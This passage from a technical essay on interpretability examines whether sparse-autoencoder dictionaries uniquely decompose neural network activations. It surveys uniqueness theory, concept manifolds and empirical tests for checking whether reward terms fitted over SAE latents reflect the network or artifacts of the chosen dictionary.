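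The error term should use the same $u$ as the rest of the reward. Giving each entry of the error its own free weight would add 2,304 adjustable numbers for Gemma 2 2B, and a penalty on the weights would then determine how credit is split between the named latents and the error. A preference for caveats might then look smaller on the list because the error happened to correlate with caveats in the data.

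An investigator could also train a second SAE on the error to name some of it. When Engels and colleagues tried this, the new SAEs explained less than half of either part of the error, so most of it would remain unnamed. The new features would also depend on the second SAE's size, seed and sparsity, just as the original features depended on those of the first.

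## Whether a unique dictionary exists to be found

Dictionaries trained with different sizes, seeds or sparsity levels differ in many of their latents. Either the network has a single list of features that SAE training often misses, or it has no single list. Researchers in signal processing faced the same question before SAEs existed, in a problem called sparse dictionary learning. They assume that every data point is a weighted sum of at most $k$ directions from an unknown dictionary, $x = Dz$, and try to recover both the dictionary $D$ and the code $z$, which lists the strength of each direction.

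In this field, a dictionary counts as unique if any alternative differs only in the order and scale of its features. That is enough for a fitted goal, because its weights can be reordered and rescaled to match.

### Conditions for a unique answer

The basic requirement is the spark condition. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, write it as

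$$Dz = Dz' \;\Longrightarrow\; z = z' \quad \text{for all } z, z' \text{ with at most } k \text{ nonzero entries}$$

The condition means that two different sparse codes never give the same activation. Two such codes differ in at most $2k$ entries, so the condition holds exactly when every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent.

Mutual coherence is the largest overlap between any two directions of length one:

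$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

If $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$, the spark condition holds. Coherence is easy to compute, but this test is much stricter than it needs to be.

The restricted isometry property requires any small set of directions to behave almost as though they were perpendicular. For some $\delta$ and every sufficiently sparse $z$,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

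Peng and colleagues assumed the left-hand inequality for their atomic directions, with $\delta < 1$ for all codes with up to $2k$ nonzero entries. It sets a minimum distance between the activations of different $k$-sparse codes. This distance matters for SAEs because they reconstruct imperfectly and so cannot distinguish two codes whose activations almost coincide.

Three directions in the plane are enough to test all three conditions. Let $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.71, 0.71)$, which lies halfway between the other two.

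| Condition | One active latent ($k=1$) | Two active latents ($k=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Spark | Holds, as no two directions are parallel | Fails, as $d_1 + d_2 = 1.41\,d_3$ |
| Coherence ($\mu = 0.71$) | Holds, as 0.71 is below 1 | Fails, as 0.71 is above 0.33 |
| Restricted isometry | Holds with $\delta = 0.71$ | Fails, as $z = (1, 1, -1.41)$ has length 2 but $Dz = 0$ |

With two active latents, the activation $(1, 1)$ has two explanations, and nothing in the data favours either.

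The GPT-2 dictionaries in the 96-seed study had 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, with 64 active at a time. The spark condition is not an obstacle at this size, because *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every dictionary satisfies it when the data have at least $2k$ dimensions, here 128. The coherence test, however, is impossible to pass. It requires every pair of directions to have an overlap below 0.008, but by the Welch bound, a standard result, 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions must include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.035. No dictionary of this size could pass with more than 14 active latents. Failing the test does not make a dictionary ambiguous, but it leaves restricted isometry as the useful condition, and checking that for every combination of latents is computationally infeasible.

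### Sufficiently varied data

The data must show the dictionary's directions in enough different combinations, even if the dictionary is well behaved. When only one latent is active at a time, Hillar and Sommer need only one example of each direction. When two are active, the examples that use a given pair of latents fill a plane, and any two directions in that plane reproduce them equally well. If "blue" occurs with both "square" and "circle", however, the two planes cross along the blue direction, which is the only direction that lies in both.

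For random data, Hillar and Sommer prove that $k+1$ examples of every possible combination of $k$ latents are enough to make the dictionary unique. For the GPT-2 dictionaries, this comes to more than $10^{182}$ activations, though far fewer may be enough. Garfinkle and Hillar prove uniqueness with far fewer combinations. One of their conditions is that, for any two latents, at least one combination contains the first but not the second. Their result also holds with a small amount of noise and for dictionaries that are somewhat too large.

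The world of three colours and three shapes meets their requirement if the strengths vary independently, so that some objects are strongly blue but only vaguely square. If the six directions are also linearly independent and there are enough examples of each object, their theorem gives the following guarantees for two active latents per object.

| Latents in the dictionary | True directions certain to be in it |
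|---|---|
| 6 | All 6 |
| 7 | At least 4 |
| 8 | At least 2 |
| 9 | No guarantee |

With eight latents, an alternative does exist. An SAE can drop "blue" and use three latents that are mostly blue, one with a little "square" mixed in, one with a little "circle" and one with a little "triangle". Each blue object then activates one of these and the latent for its shape. This is feature splitting, and it occurs here even though training has succeeded and the data are perfect, because the dictionary has more latents than the world has features.

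Hierarchies of features fail the requirement at any size. A medical caveat is always a caveat, so every combination that contains "medical caveat" also contains "caveat". The data therefore cannot separate the "medical caveat" direction from a mixture of the two directions. Peng and colleagues proved the same ambiguity for parent and child features.

### Why SAEs may fall outside the guarantees

These theorems apply to a dictionary that already reproduces the data almost exactly with sparse codes. SAE training may never find one, because its loss is nonconvex. Such a loss can have many separate low points, and two runs can settle in different ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the L1-penalized training problem can be rewritten in a convex form, which has no separate low points, if the dictionary has at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents for $N$ activations.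 A million activations would require about 500 billion latents.

Song and colleagues give the most favourable argument for TopK SAEs. If an SAE reconstructs sufficiently varied data perfectly, and its encoder recovers every $k$-sparse code from the activation that the code produces, then its dictionary satisfies the spark condition, so any two such SAEs must agree. In a test with 16 artificial features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time, TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty. But the TopK SAEs had the right number of latents and of active latents, and nobody knows these numbers for a language model.

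The encoder can also select the wrong latents, even when the dictionary is correct. It computes each latent's score separately, before any thresholding, but the best sparse code depends on which latents together fit the activation.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that one dictionary can give different codes for the same activation. The proof uses four directions in a plane, such as $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, 0.89)$. An encoder can write the activation $(1,1)$ as the first two directions at strength 1 each, or as the last two at 0.75 each. Both codes have two active latents and no error. If the reward is the activation's first coordinate, it equals 1 under both codes, but the first code attributes all of it to one latent, while the second splits it between two latents that contribute 0.67 and 0.33. Two investigators with identical dictionaries and weights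 could therefore give different explanations of why the network valued this input.

The researchers then made three changes to a TopK SAE. They let latents take negative strengths, so that one latent can serve for a direction and its opposite. They added a training penalty that encourages restricted isometry, but only for combinations of latents likely to occur together or be confused. And they replaced the encoder with one that revises its code over five steps. They proved that two SAEs with low reconstruction error, varied enough codes and this weaker form of restricted isometry must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes. (When they later formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they found that their original assumption about variety was too weak, and strengthened it.)

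The table shows how well separate runs agreed as the changes accumulated. "Overlap" is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, averaged over inputs.

| Design | Artificial data: dictionary similarity | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia 160M: dictionary similarity | Pythia 160M: overlap | Pythia 160M: reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
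| Negative strengths allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| Isometry penalty added | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| Five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

The results on artificial data show that agreement is possible when the data are sparse sums of fixed directions. They probably overstate the benefit of allowing negative strengths, because the artificial features had negative strengths half the time, and an ordinary TopK latent cannot represent those.

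On Pythia, the design that reconstructed activations best produced the dictionaries that agreed least with each other. The researchers think the remaining disagreement is mostly an optimisation problem, and that the dictionaries of 4,096 latents may also have been too small. They could be right, but we should also expect this result if Pythia's activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions. In that case, a more capable encoder would only find more ways to approximate them.

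### Data that were never sparse

An SAE returns a sparse dictionary whatever it is given. To find out which properties of that dictionary come from the training objective, Dorrell studies an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty and a perfect encoder. The main result is a condition that any two latents must meet when the loss is at its minimum. One consequence is that if one latent is active only when another is, the two must have the same direction.

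"Labrador" and "dog" therefore cannot both be ordinary latents, however the network represents them. The SAE must either split "dog" into breeds or keep the "dog" latent from firing on labradors. Both options make the latents mutually exclusive, so Dorrell treats the second, absorption, as a form of splitting. If such a dictionary contains no hierarchy, that is no evidence that the network lacks one.

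An SAE for GPT-2 fitted this prediction. On the kind of text used for training, Dorrell found no pair among 3,700 latents that broke the condition. Some pairs broke it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, for which the SAE had not been optimised. But the analysis covers only the L1 penalty. Peng and colleagues, who instead set the number of active latents directly, found general and specific latents together in their largest dictionaries.

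Some quantities are not sparse. Suppose a network has one direction for tone, with polite text at one end and rude text at the other, and nearly every sentence falls somewhere along it. SAE latents cannot be negative, so the lowest-loss solution is a pair of latents that point in opposite directions. Dorrell proves that two latents always suffice for a single quantity, and that one is enough if the penalty is very weak and the quantity is at its minimum on more than half the inputs. A reward of 2 per unit of politeness would then appear on a scorecard as two terms, a liking for politeness at 2 and a dislike of rudeness at −2, even though it is one preference.

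Very large dictionaries do not solve the problem. An L1 penalty is always lower for one latent that points straight at an activation than for several that add up to it. As the dictionary grows, the best solution therefore approaches one latent for every direction in which the data lie, measured from the SAE's bias. A large enough dictionary would be a list of the training examples, so someone hoping to find the network's features by scaling would have to stop at the right size.

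### Concepts that lie on curves

The features described so far are each a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give evidence that many concepts need more than one. They fed Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as the day, a colour or a temperature, and plotted the activations from one layer. The days of the week formed a loop. Colours formed a curved bowl, with hue varying around it and lightness as the other dimension. They call such shapes manifolds, but note that the word may prove too strict.

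The shapes affect what the model does. When the researchers moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples towards the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. The same held for tasks such as describing a temperature in words. This is good evidence for the concepts they tested, but they chose those concepts because the concepts vary continuously, so we cannot infer from this result what share of a network's features are like this.

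An SAE can represent a curve in two ways. It can *capture* the curve by using the same few latents for every point, with directions that together span the curve's subspace, or it can *tile* the curve by giving each stretch its own latents. In a test with 48 artificial manifolds, capture worked best when about four latents were active. With fewer, the SAE broke the curves into pieces, and with more, it spread them over many redundant latents.

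Bhalla and colleagues trained five designs of SAE on Llama and counted how many latents it took to rebuild each curve. Reconstruction quality levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the curve occupied. The SAEs mixed capture and tiling, which the researchers call dilution. On the curve for years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so became active once a decade, while others indicated the decade. On the curve for weekdays, different latents dominated on different days.

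### Two tilings of the week

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling explains why dictionaries change with the seed, since a curve can be divided in several equally good ways. This would affect a fitted goal.

Suppose the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart, and an SAE has four latents for them but can use only one per day. The error is lowest when three latents each cover a pair of neighbouring days, pointing midway between the two, and the fourth covers the remaining day. Each paired day then has a squared error of 0.19 and the single day has none, for an average of 0.16. There are seven such arrangements, one for each choice of single day, all with the same error and sparsity, so the one the SAE learns depends on the random seed.

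Suppose the network's reward is linear in the activation, with a direction that points midway between Saturday and Sunday. The actual reward is 0.90 for both weekend days, 0.22 for Friday and Monday, −0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and −1 for Wednesday. Projecting this direction onto the latents of two tilings gives these scorecards.

| First SAE | Weight | Second SAE | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
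| Sunday | 0.90 | Saturday | 0.90 |
| Friday and Saturday | 0.62 | Sunday and Monday | 0.62 |
| Monday and Tuesday | −0.22 | Thursday and Friday | −0.22 |
| Wednesday and Thursday | −0.90 | Tuesday and Wednesday | −0.90 |

One investigator reports that the network likes Sundays best, and the other reports that it likes Saturdays best. The first assigns Friday and Saturday the same value, 0.56, though the network strongly prefers Saturday. The two investigators could still agree on the reward's direction within the plane, which points toward the weekend.

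Seven latents would remove the ambiguity by giving each day its own, but this works only because there are just seven days. Hue varies continuously, so if colours are spread evenly around the circle, an investigator can rotate any set of evenly spaced latents by a few degrees and get another tiling that is just as good. Capture isn't unique either, because if strengths may be negative, any two perpendicular directions in the plane reconstruct every point on the circle exactly.

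### If a true list of atoms exists

One view is that the network has a list of atomic features, which present SAEs find imperfectly. Its supporters can cite the many latents that recur across seeds, sizes and training texts, which would be surprising if all decompositions were equally good. Garfinkle and Hillar mention an older, similar example: different algorithms trained on different collections of natural images learn similar small striped patterns. The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues explains why the common features would appear first. On this view, dictionaries disagree because they have too few latents, too few active latents or too little training.

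The weakness of this view is that it offers no way to know when the list is complete. The guarantees no longer hold once a dictionary has too many latents, and Dorrell's result shows that an L1 penalty then keeps splitting features into finer pieces. Curved concepts such as hue also fit this view poorly, because each atom is a single direction.

If the view is right, a fitted goal could be a fact about the network's own variables. "The network adds 2 for anything blue" would be true or false, just as a statement about a line of code is. The names, values and predictions could then all be correct, although the ambiguities of IRL would remain.

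### If the true units are subspaces

Another view is that true units exist but can each have several dimensions. This would explain why some latents recur in every run while others, such as the unstable ones in GPT-2, vary between runs but stay within a shared region.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) provides further support. The latents in its autoencoders are quadratic functions of the activation, $z_i = x^\top W_i\, x$, so a single latent can respond to an ellipsoidal region instead of everything on one side of a boundary. Versions trained with different assumptions about the shape of concepts recovered the same subspace of the activations but had different dictionary entries.

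These quadratic latents would make a poor reward basis on their own. Each has the same value for an activation $x$ and for $-x$, so no weighted sum of them can express a reward that is linear in $x$, since such a reward changes sign with $x$. They may be more useful for finding the subspaces in which to describe a goal.

On this view, a fitted goal could be a fact about how the reward varies across each subspace, and describing it with named latents can mislead. Suppose temperature lies on an arc, with cold at −60 degrees, mild at 0 and hot at 60, and the reward's direction points at mild. The network then values mild weather at 1 and both extremes at 0.5. An SAE with one latent pointing at "hot" and another at "cold" reconstructs every point on the arc exactly, with mild as the sum of the two. Each latent has a weight of 0.5, so the scorecard lists a liking for heat and a liking for cold,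 and a reader would hardly guess that the network prefers mild weather to both.

The subspaces are hard to find. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents using a statistical model of which ones tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing decoder directions did not recover the groups. But they call such grouping an unreliable workaround, because many latents take part in several concepts. Anyone who states a goal in terms of subspaces therefore has to show that the division into subspaces is reproducible.

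### If no decomposition is privileged

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) questions whether there are true units of either kind. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts that networks represent many things as directions. The stronger hypothesis, which Smith questions, is that a network's whole computation consists of such directions, each with a meaning that people can understand in isolation. Smith thinks researchers have come to assume this stronger claim because of evidence for the weaker one.

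Smith doubts that the world comes already divided into simple concepts. It is unclear, for example, whether "dog" is one concept or a combination of breeds. Smith also points out that a program may contain a variable, such as a count of how many times a loop has run, that has a clear role but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. Nobody could identify such a variable in a network from the texts that activate it. Smith concludes that the meaning of a component depends on how the network uses it. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that the title should have said the hypothesis "is wrong", and recommended SAEs as tools for exploration.

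The post *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* develops a similar view with an example. A network sorts 20 pictures of red or blue eggs and cubes. We can describe it with two features (colour and shape), four (one for each kind of object) or 20 (one for each picture), and each description can be accurate. The four-feature description is useful for testing even if the network computes with colour and shape, because an investigator can check each kind of object separately. According to the post, though, a description that uses different features from the network's own will probably generalise differently.

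If dictionaries are only tools, a fitted goal's list of terms is a summary that an investigator may find more or less useful, and two different lists can both be acceptable. The values and predictions can still be right or wrong, because the network either chooses the blue triangle or does not. A fitted goal could then at most be a fact about what the network values and does, stated in a vocabulary that the investigator chose. The investigator's choice is still constrained, because some vocabularies predict new cases better than others, as the differing predictions of the colour-and-shape dictionaries show.

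A reader commenting on Smith's post goes further and suggests that agents may represent their goals only tacitly. A chess program that searches through possible moves might reliably protect its king without any variable that stands for the king's safety, because the tendency emerges from the search as a whole. In that case, no dictionary could contain the goal, however well it described the activations. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's task choices along a direction, which is evidence that at least some preferences are represented explicitly. But those were single choices, and an agent that works towards something over many steps may not represent its aim in the same way.

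## Tests that separate a property of the network from a product of the dictionary

An investigator can test a fitted goal by changing the dictionary, or replacing it with a meaningless one, and seeing which parts of the goal change. This doesn't require settling whether a true dictionary exists. Researchers have developed several such tests, mostly for latents in general rather than for the terms of a reward.

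### Rewards already fitted over latents

Most of this work concerns reward models. In 2024, two researchers trained SAEs on six layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model and looked for the latents that most affected its score. Latents for web addresses lowered the score, and latents for "Thank you" and "No problem" raised it. Adding those phrases to an answer raised its score, but removing the latents did not eliminate the whole increase.

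Zhang and colleagues built SARM, a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of latents, so it has the same form as a fitted goal. They trained an SAE on a middle layer of Llama 3, then used the Bradley–Terry model to fit a weight for each latent to about 80,000 preference pairs. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model picks the better answer, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1.

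They also refitted a smaller version with five dictionary sizes and five sparsity levels, and its overall score stayed between 62.0 and 63.9. Of the tests in these studies, this comes closest to refitting a goal across dictionaries. But they compared only benchmark scores, not weights or named terms, and reported no repeats with another seed. The score in one of the benchmark's six categories also varied much more than the overall score, ranging from 70.8 to 86.3 across the sparsity levels.

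SARM's weights are hard to read as a description of Llama's own preferences, because Zhang and colleagues trained the layers below the SAE along with those weights and kept the SAE fixed. The network could therefore adapt to the dictionary, and another dictionary might have produced a different network.

*SparseRM* describes a reward model built on 256 latents that are active more often on preferred answers than on rejected ones, or the reverse. The model projects the activation onto each latent's decoder direction and feeds the results to a small neural network, so no latent has a single weight. With Gemma 2 9B, it chose the preferred answer 90 to 94 per cent of the time on three datasets. The experiments vary the layer and the number of selected latents, but use only one public SAE per layer.

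Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained an SAE on a reward model for safety. They used GPT-4o to pick 32 safety-related latents from those that best distinguished preferred from rejected answers. Their score adds the activations of the safe latents and subtracts those of the unsafe ones. To test it, they reversed the labels on the 5 per cent of training pairs that most strongly favoured safety by this score, then trained a new reward model. The new model's safety score fell from 92.3 to 71.8, whereas reversing random labels had almost no effect. When they halved or doubled the dictionary size or the number of active latents, the safety score still fell, to between 65.0 and 72.7. The method therefore works with several dictionaries, but these results do not show whether the same concepts appeared in each one.

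One of the latents that SAFER counts as unsafe has the label "harmful or unsafe content", but GPT-4o's longer explanation describes the latent's texts as stressing respect and avoiding harm. One example is a refusal to give tips for an attack in the video game *Dark Souls*. The preference data ranks a helpful answer above this refusal. The latent may respond to needless refusals. If so, the label suggests nearly the opposite of what the reward model penalizes.

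None of these three studies compares weights or named terms between dictionaries, so evidence that such terms would survive a change of dictionary must come from other work.

### A separation that was mostly about finished answers

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) used rewards to choose an SAE's training data. They took a language model's attempts at problems during reinforcement learning and selected 1,000 with high rewards and 1,000 with low ones. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for these texts.

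They measured how well the latents separated the two groups with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 if points lie much nearer to their own group than to the other, and close to 0 if the groups overlap. With all the latents, the groups overlapped almost completely. They then kept only the latents that could each distinguish the groups on their own, and used UMAP to map the result into a few dimensions. For comparison, they applied the same procedure to a public SAE trained on ordinary text without the reward. None of its latents met the selection threshold, so they used the 50 that differed most between the groups.

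| | SAE trained on the selected attempts | SAE trained without the reward |
|---|---|---|
| All latents | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| Selected latents | 0.79 | 0.02 |

The first SAE's score of 0.79 does not show that it had found features of good reasoning, because much of the separation between high-reward and low-reward attempts came from whether the answer was complete. Nagilla and colleagues also trained a classifier that used only the words and phrases in each text. It gave a random high-reward attempt a higher score than a random low-reward one 83 per cent of the time in cross-validation, and 75 per cent of the time on held-out texts. Another classifier used only the text's length, whether its reasoning section had an end marker, and whether it contained a boxed final answer. It scored the high-reward attempt higher 70 per cent of the time, though this figure varied a lot between splits of the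 data. A boxed answer appeared in 99 per cent of the high-reward attempts and 69 per cent of the low-reward ones.

The 0.79 is also inflated, because the latents were selected and the separation measured on the same texts, in a single run. The two SAEs differed in training text as well as reward, since only the first had trained on this kind of problem-solving text. Isolating the effect of the reward would require training the same SAE on unselected attempts.

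If a term in a fitted goal tracks completeness but is named "sound reasoning", retraining the dictionary with new seeds would probably not expose the mistake. Completeness is a real property of the texts, so other dictionaries may well represent it too, and the misnamed term could reappear every time. Before accepting a term's name, an investigator needs to check whether simpler properties, such as length and format, explain the term.

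### Comparing rewards instead of weights

The most direct test of a fitted goal is to repeat the whole fit with other dictionaries. Comparing the weights can mislead, since different weights can express the same reward. Comparing the rewards' values can also mislead, because rewards that differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution or scale lead to the same choices of policy.

STARC metrics (short for "standardised reward comparison") remove these differences before comparing. One version starts by choosing any fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the total discounted reward that this policy can expect from state $s$. The metric replaces the reward $R$ by

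$$C(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big] - V^\pi(s)$$

which measures how much better action $a$ is than following the policy. It then divides $C$ by its overall size and takes the distance between the results for the two rewards.

We can try this on the coding agent that chooses between submitting a program immediately and testing it first. The discount rate is 0.9, and the fixed policy picks one at random.

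| | Submit untested | Run tests | Submit after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped reward | 1 | 9 | −9 |
| $C$ for both of these | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Reward for tested submissions only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $C$ for this reward | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

The plain and shaped rewards look very different, but the STARC distance between them is zero. The plain reward looks more like the one given only for tested submissions, but their distance is the largest possible because they rank the agent's options in opposite orders. A small STARC distance limits how badly an agent that optimises one reward can do by the other in the same environment.

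When a choice has no later consequences, such as picking one of two answers, there is no shaping to remove. Comparing two rewards then means subtracting each prompt's average from each reward and correlating the results on the same answers.

This test can show that two dictionaries give the same reward, but not that the reward is right, since both may omit the same thing. The full metric requires an environment and a discount rate, which an investigator would have to guess for a chat model.

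### Removing matched latents

Comparing whole rewards doesn't test the individual terms. To test a term, an investigator can remove its latent's contribution from the activation, run the network's later layers, and record what changes. If a latent from another SAE is a true counterpart, removing it should change the same things.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tried this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 latents from each, and matched them with latents in the other four by decoder direction. Let $\delta$ be the change in the network's output after removing a latent and $\delta'$ the change after removing its match instead. The error, summed over 500 images, is

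$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

and a pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A match whose effect has the right direction but half the right size just passes.

| Setting | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Latents that passed with all four other SAEs, of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 |
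| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 |

The control pairs almost never passed. When Li matched latents with those of SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. The pairs that did pass are therefore good evidence that the SAEs had found some of the same ways to influence the network.

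Pairs with similar directions could still fail. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with a similarity above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder directions failed. For pairs with weaker matches, Li also tried replacing the matched latent with a weighted combination of all the second SAE's latents. At most 11 of these pairs passed in any setting, so only a few of the missing latents had merely split into several.

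Running the later layers for every pair is slow, but comparing what the two latents add at their own layer gives nearly the same answer. That error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the similarity of the two latents' activations across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Whatever the value of $r$, the error can be 0.25 or less only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. The usual matching threshold of 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose. The cheaper check gave the wrong answer for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. At layer 6 of DINOv2 it took about a hundredth of a second per pair, compared with about one second for the full test.

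We can adapt the cheaper check to a fitted reward, where a latent contributes its weight times its activation. If $q$ is the second weight divided by the first, the error in the contribution is

$$1 + (qr)^2 - 2qr\rho$$

If the two latents have identical activations, the term passes when the second weight is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the first. If the weight instead falls from 0.6 to −0.15, which can happen at a decoder similarity of 0.7, the error is 1.56 and the term clearly fails.

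A latent that passes may still be a composite that every SAE learns, and its name may still be wrong. Li tried to check whether names carried over between seeds, but could name fewer than one latent in ten from the available object annotations. Nobody has yet reported the pass rate for a language model's reward terms, and it is hard to guess because the rate varied widely across just three vision settings.

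### Random dictionaries and raw activations

If a meaningless dictionary does as well as a trained one on a test, passing that test is poor evidence that the trained dictionary's terms are meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built such dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B by fixing parts of an SAE at their random starting values. They report in their summary that these SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on label accuracy (0.87 against 0.90), predicting a concept from a single latent (0.69 against 0.72), and editing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

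Their strongest results come from SAEs whose decoder directions could move, but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random start. These SAEs could still learn a good deal, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any feature perpendicular to that start ($0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$). When the directions could not move at all, variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6 in another. Completely random directions did match the trained SAE at predicting a concept from one latent, but with 73,728 latents to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance.

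Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether good reconstruction implies that an SAE has found the right features. They generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. All four SAE designs had the correct size and number of active latents, and each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. The generated features occurred independently of one another, unlike real features.

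*SparseRM* includes the same kind of comparison for a reward model. The table shows how often the model picked the preferred answer for each of four kinds of input.

| Input to the reward model | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of the selected latents | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Projections onto the selected latents' directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
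| Raw activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The selected latents predict with 94.4 per cent accuracy, while random directions reach 93.0 per cent. Only the difference, which ranges from 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points across the datasets, is evidence that the latents' directions are special. Predictive accuracy is therefore a weak test. Removing matched latents is a much stronger one, since random directions never passed it.

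In the last row, which uses no dictionary, rewards fitted to the raw activation did about two points better than rewards fitted to the latents' activations. This is the kind of gap we would expect if the dictionary omitted a preference. But the raw fit is an imperfect standard because it can use information in the activation that plays no part in the network's choices. It may also generalise worse. When the researchers used both kinds of reward model to filter training data for a chat model, the one using latent directions gave better results on all three datasets, by 0.3 to 1.2 points.

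### Whether the effects of latents add up

A weighted-sum reward assumes that each latent contributes the same amount regardless of which others are active. This holds at a given layer if the reward is linear in that layer's activation. But the network's behaviour also depends on later layers, where latents can strengthen or cancel each other's effects.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how often this happens. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed different subsets of them, and recorded a behaviour such as the network's preference for the grammatically correct verb. They then fitted a separate effect for each latent and calculated how much of the variation in that behaviour across other subsets these effects failed to explain.

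For example, suppose the agent that gets 1 for a blue square and 0 for everything else has one latent for "blue" and another for "square". Keeping or removing each latent gives four combinations, and the reward is 1 only when both are kept. Adding a separate effect for each latent explains at most two thirds of the variation in reward across these combinations. For the agent that gets 2 for anything blue and 1 for anything square, separate effects explain all of the variation.

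Ma and colleagues found some unexplained variation in all 57 of their combinations of model, layer and behaviour, but it was often small. They also rotated the 16 contributions into random mixtures that spanned the same subspace and had the same total. In all 18 comparisons, the effects of the original latents added up better than those of the mixtures. For verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the unexplained share was 2 per cent for the latents and 12 per cent for the mixtures. This is some evidence that individual latents mean more than the subspace they span. But they compared the latents only with random mixtures, and latents from another seed might add up just as well.

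Separate effects worked much less well for steering, where the experimenter combines several latents' directions to change the model's behaviour. On a set of exam questions, the order predicted from separate effects had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual order. Including effects for pairs of latents raised the correlation to 0.78. A fitted goal may therefore be accurate for ordinary answers but predict poorly when someone changes several of its terms at once.

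Additivity does not identify the right dictionary, because effects add up in every basis, including the rotated ones, if the later layers respond linearly to the changes. A dictionary with a single "blue square" latent would also pass the additivity test for the blue-square agent, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

### New situations

To see whether a fitted goal predicts behaviour, it must be tested on choices unlike those used to fit it. Randomly held-out examples are usually too similar. A better test leaves whole topics out of the fit, or changes something that shouldn't affect the choice if the named terms are right.

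Rewording is a useful change of this kind. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models whose preferences reverse when the answers are reworded without changing their meaning. In one example, a reward model preferred the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence to a wrong one. The preference reversed when the researchers added a warning to the correct answer and a line calling the wrong answer helpful and safe. A scorecard for this model that listed only "factual accuracy" would predict no change. One that also listed "reassuring phrases" might predict the reversal, and would be the better description of the model.

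An investigator with several refits can also search a large pool of new prompts for those on which the refitted rewards disagree most, then see what the network chooses on them. In the example of coloured shapes, this search would find the blue triangle, which scores 2 under one dictionary and 0 under the other. Random testing could miss it for a long time.

Correct predictions do not show that the feature names are right, as the example of formal tone and genuine sources showed. The search for disagreements misses anything that all the dictionaries omit, so the test set should include prompts on which the refits disagree with the reward fitted to raw activations.

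### Findings that do not depend on one latent

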